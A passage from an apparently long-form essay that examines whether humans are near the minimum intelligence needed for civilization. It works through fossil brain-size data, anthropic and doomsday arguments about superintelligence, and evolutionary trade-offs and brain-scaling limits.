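However, brain size may not have grown in a straight line. Gingerich argues that proportional change matters more than absolute change, and fits a constant percentage rate to 233 fossils, which gives growth of about 0.4% every 10,000 years. The same percentage adds more volume to our large brains than it did to brains three million years ago, so the overshoot is nearly twice what a straight line gives.

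| Delay before farming | Overshoot at 3 cc per 10,000 years | Overshoot on Gingerich's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 years | 12 cc (0.1 standard deviations) | 23 cc (0.2) |
| 120,000 years | 36 cc (0.3) | 69 cc (0.5) |
| 300,000 years | 90 cc (0.7) | 166 cc (1.2) |
| 500,000 years | 150 cc (1.2) | 265 cc (2.1) |

The delay would be shortest if people became capable of civilization only about 50,000 years ago. *Expanding the causal menu* recounts that archaeologists long believed modern behavior appeared suddenly in Europe around then. Many now think it developed gradually and over a wider area. The delay would be longest if people were already capable around the time of the last ancestors we shared with Neanderthals.

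Converting these volumes into intelligence is harder, because we can't use the relationship between brain volume and test scores in living people to estimate how much intelligence our ancestors gained as their brains grew and changed. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of only 0.28 between the two in a sample of 18,426 people. If we applied that figure to the past, 90 cc would correspond to about three IQ points, and the entire growth of 900 cc to only 30. *Australopithecus* would then have had an average IQ of 70, which is absurd.

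The overshoot is safer to express as a share of the total rise in intelligence since *Australopithecus*. In any unit in which intelligence rose steadily over those three million years, a delay of 300,000 years means an overshoot of a tenth of that rise.

### Was the rise steady?

The model gives a small overshoot only if intelligence rose in small steps. Suppose instead that a new species appeared with brains 200 cc larger than its parent species had, and that the minimum was equally likely to lie anywhere in between. The new species would start, on average, 100 cc above the minimum, before any delay.

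Some researchers have thought that human evolution happened in jumps. *Through Time and Across Traits* cites the view of Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge that individual species in our family hardly changed, and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species did better than smaller-brained ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* criticizes the field's long attachment to the idea of a single, steadily changing lineage.

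The largest recent analysis favors gradual growth. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied 285 skulls from humans and their extinct relatives. Because the family tree, the dates and the body weights are uncertain, they ran each model 1,000 times with different plausible versions of all three. Brain size relative to body size increased over time within species, and the appearance of new species did not explain the growth. Growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. The gradual pattern makes a large jump less likely, but because growth sped up, an average over three million years may understate how fast brains were growing near the end.

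Gingerich's data support the same conclusion for much of the recent past. He finds little brain growth between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, then a second period of growth that lasted until about 10,000 years ago. Yet the oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, already have brain volumes within today's range, according to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*. Their braincases are long rather than round like ours, so the brain's organization may have kept changing after its volume had largely stopped growing. Brains have even shrunk slightly since the end of the last ice age.

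We therefore don't know *r* for the period that matters most. It could be a few times the long-run average, or close to zero. If it was close to zero because intelligence had leveled off long before civilization began, as the sweet-spot claim implies, we can't use the model to estimate how far we are above the minimum. Intelligence could have leveled off well above the minimum, and civilization could have begun only much later, when other conditions were right.

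### Why did civilization take so long?

Our species is 250,000 to 300,000 years old, and the earliest domesticated cereals are 11,000 to 12,000 years old. People therefore lived without farming for about 95% of our species' existence. Either they had not yet reached the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization, or reaching it did not quickly lead to one.

Hanson's estimates suggest that culture could develop very slowly even among capable people. He estimates that the hunter-gatherer economy doubled every 224,000 years. At the straight-line rate, evolution adds 67 cc of brain in that time, compared with about 0.25 cc during one doubling of a farming economy. So culture far outpaces genes from farming onward, but not obviously before it. If people who had reached the minimum intelligence for civilization still needed two or three of these slow doublings before they could farm, the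 delay would be half a million years or more.

Climate may explain why the wait ended when it did. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes how the rapid climate swings of the ice age died down about 11,700 years ago, while the world became warmer and wetter. Carbon dioxide also rose, from an ice-age level of 180 to 200 parts per million to about 270 later. At the ice-age level, many of the wild plants that later became crops grew poorly, and *Uncooling the planet* argues that planting them would have offered little advantage over foraging.

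The strongest evidence for an outside trigger is that farming began in so many places. *Let's go fishing* reports that people domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions, that the dates of the first domesticated species are surprisingly similar, and that specialists still disagree about the cause. A late rise in intelligence would explain this poorly. If brain volume were what counted, two separate populations whose averages differed by only 10 cc would reach the minimum about 33,000 years apart at the straight-line rate of evolution, so populations on different continents would be unlikely to reach it together. They more probably all inherited the necessary abilities from common ancestors and began farming once the climate allowed it.

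It is less clear how long those abilities had existed. *How minimal is our intelligence?* suggests that nobody started a civilization during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, because people lacked a genetic change that came about 80,000 years ago and had nothing to do with intelligence. The change let people make a fatty acid that the brain needs instead of getting it from fish, so they could leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa and eventually settle in the Fertile Crescent, where wild grains were plentiful. This explanation depends heavily on one gene. People may simply have been too few, or have known too little, to take advantage of the warmth. Or they may have been slightly below the minimum intelligence for civilization, in which case they started one less than 120,000 years after reaching that minimum and exceeded it by very little.

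Accumulated knowledge mattered once farming had begun. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that early farmers in the Fertile Crescent increased in number no faster than hunter-gatherers in western North America. The farmers stored grain in crude stone pits by 9500 BCE, but took until about 6000 BCE to develop buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. Centralized states appeared only about 5,000 years ago, according to *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins*. Evolution could have added only about 2 cc to the brain between the first farms and the first states, so genes can't explain much of what changed.

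None of this refutes Bostrom's claim, because waiting for a better climate or more knowledge only makes *D* longer. The last ice age lasted about 100,000 years, and our brains had been growing for about three million. Even if people were ready for civilization when the ice age began, it delayed them by only about 3% of that time. To put us far above the minimum, the delay would have to be more like a million years. We can't rule that out, since nobody knows whether *Homo erectus*, which lived well over a million years ago, could have founded a civilization with enough time and a suitable climate. But several warm periods passed during that time without any farming that archaeologists have found, and each is some evidence that our ancestors were not yet capable of it.

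### The minimum of what?

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, yet they died out some 40,000 years ago without ever farming. This suggests that brain volume alone doesn't determine whether a species can build a civilization. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a meter tall that lived on an Indonesian island, makes volume look even less decisive. Its brain was only about 430 cc, the size of a great ape's, yet it made sophisticated tools.

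Neanderthals could still have been above the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization. They lived in small, scattered groups in a harsh climate, and small groups easily lose skills when the few people who have them die. The usual example from our own species is Tasmania, where people seem to have stopped using several of their ancestors' tools after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. Archaeologists dispute how much was lost and why. Perhaps Neanderthals would have built cities if our species had not displaced them. In that case, humans got there before an equally able rival.

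Or the missing ability may have been something other than general problem-solving. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a paper on social learning, argues that a population of modestly intelligent people can produce better techniques than any lone genius by choosing and improving ideas over generations. Sometimes faithfully copying one's elders is also safer than trusting one's own judgment. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by long soaking and toasting. After a shorter treatment, the remaining doses are too small to taste but still do serious harm over the years, so someone who trusted his own judgment might skip the tedious steps without noticing the danger.

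Language is another candidate for what gave humans their advantage. The essay *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that orangutans with language but no other improvement might eventually outcompete humans without language. If so, we can't infer from spaceflight that a human brain without language is much better at solving problems than an ape's. A commenter on the essay replies that the argument about minimums applies to language too. On this view, humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, because otherwise they would have built a civilization sooner.

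The reply is right only about the last ability to arrive. Suppose civilization needs both problem-solving and language, and that our ancestors reached the minimum for problem-solving two million years ago but the minimum for language only 100,000 years ago. Their language would have had little time to improve beyond what civilization required. Their problem-solving would have had 20 times as long, and could now be far above the minimum. So the claim should be that humans are only just good enough at *something* civilization needs. We don't know which ability that is, and it may not be what people usually mean by intelligence.

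The minimum average intelligence needed for civilization also depends on population size. Suppose farming needed an insight that only someone four standard deviations above average would have, which is about one person in 32,000. If evolution raised the average by 0.7 standard deviations, about one person in 2,100 would qualify, or 15 times as many. A population 15 times larger would have the same number of such people without any rise in the average. A large, well-connected population could therefore start a civilization with a lower average intelligence than a small one would need.

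### How much room is there above us?

If humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization, we are probably not also at the maximum that physics allows. Technically Exists makes this inference, arguing that there is no reason for the two levels to coincide. This seems sound for machines, since the minimum depends on what farming, writing and metalworking require, while the maximum depends on the limits of computation.

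The inference is weaker for animals, because of another selection effect. Suppose that every lineage has its own biological limit on intelligence, set by the drawbacks of a larger brain, and that few of those limits are high enough for civilization. Then the lineages that build one will mostly have limits only slightly above the minimum. Similarly, if men average 175 centimeters with a standard deviation of 7, those taller than two meters exceed that mark by less than 2 centimeters on average. We could therefore be near both the minimum for civilization and the limit for a primate. Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that humans have reached the biological limit, but our closeness to the minimum is not much evidence that we haven't.

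We can't estimate how far intelligence could exceed ours from the fact that we are near the minimum, because the overshoot, *r* × *D*, doesn't depend on the maximum. Our ancestors would have started farming at the same time and with the same brains whether the greatest possible intelligence was only 10% above the minimum or a thousand times above it. To estimate the maximum, we need other evidence, such as the physical limits of computers or the scores of AI systems on tasks where we know the best possible result.

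We also can't infer how hard it is to exceed human intelligence. As far as the fossils show, natural selection improved our ancestors' brains without special difficulty at the human level, but engineers use different methods and may meet obstacles that evolution did not. Bostrom writes that AI might pass the human level without slowing down. The minimum claim removes one reason to expect a slowdown there, but it doesn't imply that progress beyond it will be fast.

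An AI doesn't have to reach the minimum intelligence humans needed to start a civilization from nothing before it matters, because it enters one that already has libraries, factories and the internet.

Humans stayed near the minimum because evolution is so slow that even 300,000 years gave our ancestors little time to improve. Engineers change AI systems much faster. If AI takes ten years to transform the economy after it first becomes capable of doing so, the systems at the end of that decade could be far more capable than those at the start.

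## If superintelligence is possible, why do we find ourselves human?

If AI comes to far surpass people, machines may end up doing most of the thinking in the history of the universe. Human minds would then belong to a brief early stage, and it would be a strange coincidence that we are living in it. Some people therefore make the typical-observer claim that, since we are human, most minds are probably at roughly the human level and superintelligent ones will never be common.

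Pereira makes the case in detail in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to the widest reference class available, all conscious observers in all of space and time.

### Weighing minds instead of counting them

This choice is a problem because animals vastly outnumber people. If many of them are conscious, a randomly chosen observer on Earth would almost certainly not be human, even if we counted only mammals.

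Pereira's solution is to give larger minds more weight, which extends an idea of Bostrom's. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom replaces whole observers with observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. A mind that lasts 80 years therefore counts for more than one that lasts a second, and a mind on a faster computer may have more moments per second. In a footnote, Bostrom asks whether clearer or more intense moments should also count for more. Pereira turns this suggestion into a rule called the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. Under this rule, we should reason as if we had drawn a random piece of all conscious experience, so a mind's chance of being picked is proportional to how much experience it contains. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans.

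Humans are typical under this rule only if a human mind contains far more experience than an animal's. Nobody knows how to measure that, though Pereira suggests something like Φ, a measure of consciousness from integrated information theory. Counting neurons would not make humans typical. Eight billion human brains contain roughly 7 × 10²⁰ neurons, about one in 14,000 of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for all living animals. For humans to have half of all the experience on Earth today, each human neuron would have to count about 14,000 times as much as a neuron in another animal. Over the whole history of animal life, the human share would be far smaller.

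Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, keeps humans typical differently, by removing most animals from the reference class. He estimates that if every animal down to the size of a tiny worm were conscious, a randomly chosen one would have about a one in 100,000 chance of weighing more than ten kilograms. Since we weigh more than that, he concludes that most small animals are probably not conscious, although he finds no significant evidence against consciousness in mammals. Standish counts each conscious animal once. If we counted machines the same way, a single enormous superintelligence would hardly change the total, and only a large population of superintelligences would make humans unusual.

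Both writers assume that we are typical and adjust something else to fit. But the abundance of animals could equally be evidence that we are not typical. Pereira introduces his weighting because the unweighted rule fails for animals, the only case we can already test. The weighted rule's success with animals is therefore no reason to trust its predictions about machines.

### Pereira's three premises

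Pereira takes the term "AI++" from Chalmers for an AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He then argues as follows:

1. If we create one AI++, many will follow, made either by us or by other AI++s.
2. If there are many AI++s, they will dominate the total of conscious experience.
3. AI++s probably do not dominate that total, because we would then be far less intelligent than the mind behind a typical piece of experience.

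He concludes that we will probably not create AI++. The first premise isn't essential, since a single AI that kept growing could also dominate the total. Some people who don't share his conclusion support the second premise. In *The Universe Learning Itself*, Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) suggest that if civilizations commonly build machine minds that outlast them, a random observer in a large universe might be more likely to be artificial than biological.

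Pereira thinks his argument also makes human-level AI less likely, because AI development might stop anywhere short of AI++. Similarly, learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely that the road is at least ten miles long. He allows that the probability of human-level AI could still be over 50%.

Pereira then considers whether superintelligence could exist without making us unusual, since superintelligent machines might use most of their computing power to simulate worlds full of people like us. He replies that no computer can fully simulate its own universe in real time, just as a home computer can't emulate a machine more powerful than itself. Simulated worlds would therefore tend to have fewer conscious minds than the worlds that contain them. A simulation could hold more minds if it left out most of their surroundings, but Pereira thinks their lives would be impoverished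 and sees no reason to believe that we live in one.

This reply is weak. A simulation of human life doesn't need to reproduce every atom of a distant star, or even of the next room, to give people experiences like ours. Premise 2 depends on how future computing is divided between human-like minds and superintelligent ones, and a limit on simulating whole universes doesn't determine that.

Machines might also have no experiences. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules that let him answer questions in Chinese. Searle concludes that a digital computer, which also only follows rules, understands nothing. Pereira answers that single neurons understand nothing either, yet a brain does. He adds that Searle accepts that brains are machines of a kind, so engineers could still build a conscious superintelligence by copying biology. But the second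 premise requires AI++s to have most of the experience in the universe, which doesn't follow from the possibility of a conscious machine.

### How far should being human change our minds?

Suppose we start with a probability of one half that superintelligent minds will exist in large numbers. If they never do, humans have half of all weighted experience and animals the other half. If they do, the human share is one millionth. The amount of human experience is the same in both cases, so we can use it as the unit.

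| | No superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total experience | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Human share | 1/2 | 1/1,000,000 |
| SSA: prior × share | 1/4 | 1/2,000,000 |
| SIA: prior × total × share | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With SSA, the human share is the probability of finding ourselves human. Bayes' theorem gives

P(superintelligence | human) = (1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/2 × 1/1,000,000 + 1/2 × 1/2) ≈ 2 in a million.

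Even someone who was 99% sure of superintelligence at the start would end up giving it about one chance in 5,000. To end up at 50%, they would have to start with odds of 500,000 to one in its favor.

That factor of 500,000 is the total experience with superintelligence divided by the total without it, so more animal experience would make it smaller. Suppose humans had only a 14,000th of all experience without superintelligence, as the neuron count suggests, and superintelligence added a million units. The factor would then be about 72, and the probability of superintelligence would fall from one half to 1.4%. Pereira's argument therefore doesn't strictly require humans to be typical. Being human instead of an insect is surprising whether or not superintelligence ever exists, so that part of the surprise cancels. But the argument does require superintelligent minds to have vastly more experience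 than people and animals together.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a different result. Applied to weighted minds, it favors hypotheses in proportion to how much experience they contain. Before we consider that we are human, it makes superintelligence 500,000 times as likely as the alternative. Learning that we are human then reduces the odds by the same factor, which returns the probability of superintelligence to one half. The factors cancel because total experience multiplied by the human share is the amount of human experience, which is one unit under either hypothesis.

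The cancellation depends on this equality. If superintelligent machines later simulated lives like ours, and those simulations contained as much experience as the original lives, SIA would raise the probability of superintelligence to two thirds.

### The doomsday argument

An older argument uses birth order the way Pereira uses kinds of mind. Brandon Carter, who also proposed the hard steps, thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

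Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, explains the doomsday argument with two urns that look the same. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball from one of them and it is number 7. If you were equally likely to have picked either urn, the probability that you picked the small one is now 99.999%. The doomsday argument treats your place in the order of human births as the number on the ball.

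In an example from Bostrom, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and the total who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose you initially give the larger total a 95% probability. Under SSA, any particular birth rank up to 200 billion is 1,000 times as likely if the total is the smaller one. Learning that your rank is about 60 billion therefore raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%.

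Gott's version ignores prior probabilities. He reasons that if you come across something at a random time, you can be 95% confident that it will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has. The rule was right about the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. Applied to the 60 billion births so far, it predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. Bostrom objects that the rule leaves out everything else we know. For example, a terrorist with explosives in his truck should not estimate Stonehenge's future from its age. Leslie's version avoids this mistake by starting with ordinary evidence about the risks. Pereira's argument is best understood in the same way, as a reason to change a probability already estimated from other evidence.

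### How rare would superintelligence have to be?

Pereira's argument covers the whole universe, and any others that exist. He concludes that too few intelligent species build superintelligence for it to dominate experience. Our species could still be one of the few that do. The argument also doesn't identify what would stop the others. They may destroy themselves, or superintelligence may be much harder to build than people imagine.

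Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, uses civilizations instead of machines to show how rare the exceptions would have to be. A civilization that filled its galaxy might have a billion times as many members as ours. Even if only one existing civilization in ten were that large, all but one observer in 100 million would belong to a large one, yet we don't. Our position would be unsurprising only if fewer than about one civilization in a billion could grow that large.

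Olum finds it hard to imagine what would stop nearly all civilizations, since even nuclear war and natural disasters would have to spare almost none of them. His best explanation is that several obstacles act together. Nine would be enough if only one civilization in ten got past each, though he considers even this a stretch. Pereira faces the same difficulty with superintelligence. If it can spread between galaxies, a tiny fraction of civilizations could produce most of the experience in the universe, so superintelligence would have to be extraordinarily rare. Olum also takes seriously the alternative that the anthropic reasoning is mistaken.

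### Who belongs in the reference class?

The doomsday argument can count for or against superintelligence, depending on whether superintelligent minds belong in the reference class. If they do, a future full of them would make our position improbably early, so we should doubt that such a future will happen. If they don't, our early position suggests only that there will not be many more humans, and superintelligent machines might be the reason. Bostrom makes a similar point about "posthumans", descendants so altered that they fall outside the class. If they do fall outside it, the argument would show only that the change will come before vastly more humans have lived.

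Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* raises the problem of whether the reference class includes people with computers in their brains. If our descendants will colonize the galaxy only after they install such implants, and the implants exclude them from the class, then the doomsday argument gives no reason to doubt that they will colonize it.

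Leslie thought we could choose the class to suit our question. We could count descendants with godlike intelligence as human, or ask only about the future of people like us. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a similar view with an analogy from geography. Someone born at 56 degrees north belongs to many groups, and in each group the number of members born farther south gives a reasonable estimate of how many were born farther north. The groups differ in size, but this doesn't make the estimates contradictory.

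The analogy works only if each class answers a separate question. Bostrom supposes that everyone who knows Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same moment as the human species. We could then estimate when that will happen from our position among all humans, or among only those who know this. The second class is much newer, so the two estimates give different probabilities for the same event. Changing the prior doesn't help, since our ordinary evidence about the risk of extinction is the same whichever class we use.

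Very narrow reference classes lead to absurd results. If you compare yourself only with people born on or after your date of birth, you are always among the first members and should expect humanity to end at any moment. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without reference classes* doubts that there is a sharp line between observers and everything else, and asks whether you must be thinking about your own existence at the time to count.

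Pereira's weighting avoids a sharp line at the lower end, because a creature with almost no consciousness gets almost no weight, but it doesn't settle whether we should compare ourselves with machines. Bostrom allows the reference class to depend on what the observer knows at the time, and thinks the choice is partly subjective. Someone who already knows he is human could then compare himself only with other observers who know they are human. All of them are human whether or not superintelligence ever exists, so the fact that he is human would not change the probability of superintelligence.

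### Early observers are bound to be misled

Someone living in the ice age could have used the doomsday argument to conclude that few people would come after them, and they would have been badly wrong. Bostrom does not think this refutes the argument, because a good method can give a few of its users the wrong answer. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all people, 90% will be right.

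This defense works less well for Pereira. People born late in human history still don't know how many will follow them, so the guess remains useful to them, but a superintelligent mind already knows that superintelligence exists. The argument is therefore useful only to minds that live before the question is settled, and if superintelligence comes to dominate, all of those who trusted the argument will have been wrong.

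A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* illustrates this with two universes. In each, 10¹¹ humans live and then build an AI that kills them. In one universe the AI multiplies into 10⁵⁰ conscious minds, while in the other it is not conscious. Humans who apply SSA as the doomsday argument does become nearly certain that they live in the second universe. Since both universes contain the same number of humans, half of them are wrong. The reply in the discussion is that only one in 10³⁹ is wrong if we count all observers.

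Both counts are correct, but the human count seems more relevant to a human who wants a forecast. The other count is so favorable only because it includes 10⁵⁰ machines, which don't need an argument to know what they are.

### Two kinds of presumption

SIA cancels both the doomsday argument and Pereira's. The philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed an answer of this kind in 1992. Ćirković finds no compelling reason to accept SIA and considers it an ad hoc way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

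Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. By 2100, physicists have only two theories of the universe left. Both fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people think the physicists should run the experiment.

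But SSA leads to presumption too. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) notes that the doomsday argument also makes people extremely certain about things they have never observed, though in the opposite direction. Pereira's argument has the same fault. In the example with a millionth share, it gives someone who has never looked at a computer odds of 500,000 to one against superintelligence. If we shouldn't let an armchair argument settle how many observers the universe contains, we shouldn't let one settle what engineers will be able to build.

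SIA is not entirely reassuring about the future. It favors explanations of the silent sky in which many species reach our stage, so *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) concludes that the Great Filter is more likely to be ahead of us than behind us. This pessimistic forecast differs from Pereira's. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would not explain the empty sky, because it would be as visible as any other expanding civilization.

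### Doing without random sampling

We can also refuse to treat ourselves as a random sample, since no random process assigned us human minds from among all the minds in the universe. Pereira agrees that this never happened, but thinks that reasoning as if it had gives sensible probabilities. For example, suppose 95% of people carry one version of a gene and 5% carry another. Before you take a test, you should think that you probably have the common version. If you learn which version you have before you learn which is common, you should think that yours is probably the common one.

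Pereira also uses an example from Leslie to show that this kind of reasoning can include future people. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald does so, 5,000 people win and only three lose. *Antropocentric Bias* notes that the intuition is the same if we replace the people with colored balls and ask which group a ball came from, so it isn't specific to observers.

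Both examples are convincing, but in the emerald case we know that the larger group will exist, while Pereira asks whether it will. We also know that we are human, whereas the person with the emerald does not know which century he is in. Someone can therefore accept both examples without thinking that our being human makes future machines less likely.

One alternative is to condition on everything we know, apart from which observer we are. Neal proposes a rule of this kind, and *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) takes a similar approach. Each hypothesis is then judged by how likely it makes the existence of somebody with exactly our memories and evidence. Suppose that, before anybody builds a superintelligence, such a person has the same probability *q* of existing whatever happens later. Then

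P(superintelligence | evidence) = (1/2 × *q*) ÷ (1/2 × *q* + 1/2 × *q*) = 1/2.

Future machines can affect the result only if they make somebody with our present evidence more likely to exist. *Typicality, Freak Observers and the Anthropic Principle of Existence* (2007) reaches a similar position from a different rule, which uses only the chance that observers exist and ignores how many there are. Humans exist with or without later superintelligence, so that rule would not change the probability of superintelligence either.

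These approaches have difficulty with a large enough universe, where almost everything happens somewhere. Before physicists found the Higgs particle in 2012, Olum observed that they had ruled out low masses for it because their accelerators would probably have produced a light Higgs. In an infinite universe, some unlucky civilization would have failed to see a light Higgs even if it existed. If all that matters is that somebody has our evidence, no experiment could count against any theory that makes our result possible. Pereira makes a related point about Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random motions of matter. Some theories of physics imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, and physicists often take this as a reason to doubt those theories.

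So cosmology may need some form of random sampling, but that doesn't mean we must compare ourselves with every mind that will ever exist. A physicist can reject a theory if it implies that most people who ran his experiment would have seen a different result, without deciding whether he might have been a superintelligent machine.

### Conscious minds and capable machines

Even if Pereira is right about sampling, his argument limits how much experience superintelligent minds have, not what AI can do. A machine without experiences gets no weight in his calculation, however good it is at science, strategy or engineering. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* uses this to draw a different conclusion from the same evidence, that we might find ourselves human because the minds that fill the future will not be conscious in the relevant way. The post gives this idea little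 weight and leans toward the view that anthropic reasoning is a bad way to predict a civilization's future from inside it.

Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that conscious digital minds are impossible on some theories of consciousness and possible on others, and that many don't settle the question. This uncertainty greatly weakens the argument against superintelligence. Suppose we again give superintelligence a probability of one half, but think it is as likely to be conscious as not.

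| | Prior | Human share of experience | Probability after the SSA update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 2/3 |
| Superintelligence without consciousness | 1/4 | 1/2 | about 1/3 |
| Conscious superintelligence | 1/4 | 1/1,000,000 | less than 1 in a million |

The probability of superintelligence, conscious or not, falls only from one half to one third, instead of to two in a million. Even if we thought there was a 90% chance that superintelligent machines would be conscious, the probability of superintelligence would still be about 9%, almost all of it for machines that are not conscious.

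Conscious superintelligence could also exist on a small scale without making humans unusual. If each machine had a million times the weight of a human mind and ran for about as long as a human life, it would take 60,000 of them to match the experience of 60 billion people. If humans, animals and these machines each had the same total amount of experience, humans would still have a third of it all, and the SSA update would lower a 50% probability of such a future only to 40%. Far fewer than 60,000 machines of that ability might be enough to take over most of the world's research.

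## Did evolution stop at human intelligence because more would not pay?

We can learn little about future machines from the mere fact that we are human. Biology offers a more concrete reason to expect a limit near our level, the sweet-spot claim that more intelligence would have harmed our ancestors more than it helped them.

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made the best-known modern case for this in 2011. Writing about drugs that people take to think better, such as modafinil and Ritalin, they asked why we haven't already evolved sharper memory or focus if it is so useful and a small chemical change can produce it. They answered that such gains bring losses elsewhere. io9's *Why our minds have probably evolved as far as they can go* turned this into a limit on the whole species. But Hills and Hertwig wrote that trade-offs don't make the human mind optimal or impossible to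 improve, though they thought a mind enhanced in every respect extremely unlikely.

### Too much focus, too much memory

Some trade-offs arise within a single ability. Suppose you are solving a puzzle by trying one approach at a time. Staying with an approach for *t* seconds earns *F*(*t*), most of it early on, and switching to another takes *T* seconds. Your average earnings per second are *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), which are highest when

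*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*).

In words, the best time to give up is when one more second would yield less than your average gain per second. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with *F*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*) and *T* = 5. The best time to stay is then 2.9 seconds, which yields 0.104 per second. Giving up after one second yields 0.075 per second, and persisting for ten yields 0.067.

A drug that makes people persist should therefore help those who give up too soon and harm those who already persist long enough. Experiments partly support this. In a 2005 study, modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In a 2009 study of amphetamine and word associations, weak performers improved while strong performers got worse. But these patterns could also arise because people who already score near the top of a test have little room to improve, and people who happen to do well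 once tend to do less well the next time, with or without a drug.

Even if the results are right, they show a best amount of persistence, not a best amount of intelligence. Nothing in the model makes faster thinking a disadvantage. If you made progress twice as fast, going from 0.6 to 1.2, the best length of stay would fall to 1.9 seconds and your earnings would rise by a quarter.

Other trade-offs are between abilities, and the evidence for them is mixed. Coffee makes people alert but can also make them anxious and clumsy. Solomon Shereshevskii, whose apparently limitless memory the psychologist Alexander Luria studied, had trouble recognizing faces because he noticed every change of expression, but he was a single, unusual case. Savants have spectacular skills in one area and poor ones in others, but differences in how their brains developed may have caused both. Researchers have also produced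 savant-like skills in healthy people by temporarily suppressing parts of the brain, which is better evidence of a trade-off, although the skills are narrow. People with a large working memory do better on many tests but often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore, though this is arguably just successful concentration.

The weakest example is a 2006 hypothesis that selection for intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews made inherited diseases such as Tay-Sachs more common. Disease genes can also become common by chance in a population descended from few founders, and there is no good evidence that healthy carriers are more intelligent.

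People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If more of one mental ability usually meant less of another, we would expect the opposite. This doesn't refute the sweet-spot claim, but it suggests looking for the drawbacks of higher intelligence in the body, such as poorer health or lower fertility.

### What a bigger brain costs

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body spends at rest. In newborns, it uses about 60%. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel on how apes get enough energy for their brains. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their energy, and they may spend eight hours a day finding food. Humans have 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could support so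 many only because they learned to cook, which extracts more calories from the same food.

If that is right, energy once limited brain size, and a change in diet relaxed the limit. It could probably relax further. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman 2014) cites calculations that energy supply and heat alone would not limit the size of the human brain until it was at least ten times larger, because the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply it. The calculations don't show whether the benefits of such a large brain would have justified the extra food it needed.

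Wiring is a harder problem. If each of *U* units connects directly to every other, there are *U*(*U* − 1) connections, counting both directions, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the wiring. Brains avoid this by connecting mostly neighbors. Even so, white matter, the long-distance nerve fibers, grows faster than gray matter, where most of the processing happens. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that across 59 mammal species, white matter volume rises as about the 1.23 power of gray matter volume. White matter makes up 44% of the human cortex. On that trend, it would make up 48% of a cortex with twice as much gray matter, and 57% of one with ten times as much.

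This extra wiring still doesn't keep a large brain as well connected as a small one. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared brain scans from 14 primate species whose brains differed up to 350-fold in size. Larger brains had fewer long-distance connections for their size, so signals had to pass through more intermediate areas. That may matter for intelligence, since *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* found that people with higher IQs had shorter paths through their brain networks.

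Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. They travel faster along a thicker axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's signals, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%. A brain with eight times the volume of ours would be twice as far across, so its signals would have to travel twice as fast to keep delays the same. Its long axons would need to be about four times as wide, with 16 times the cross-section.

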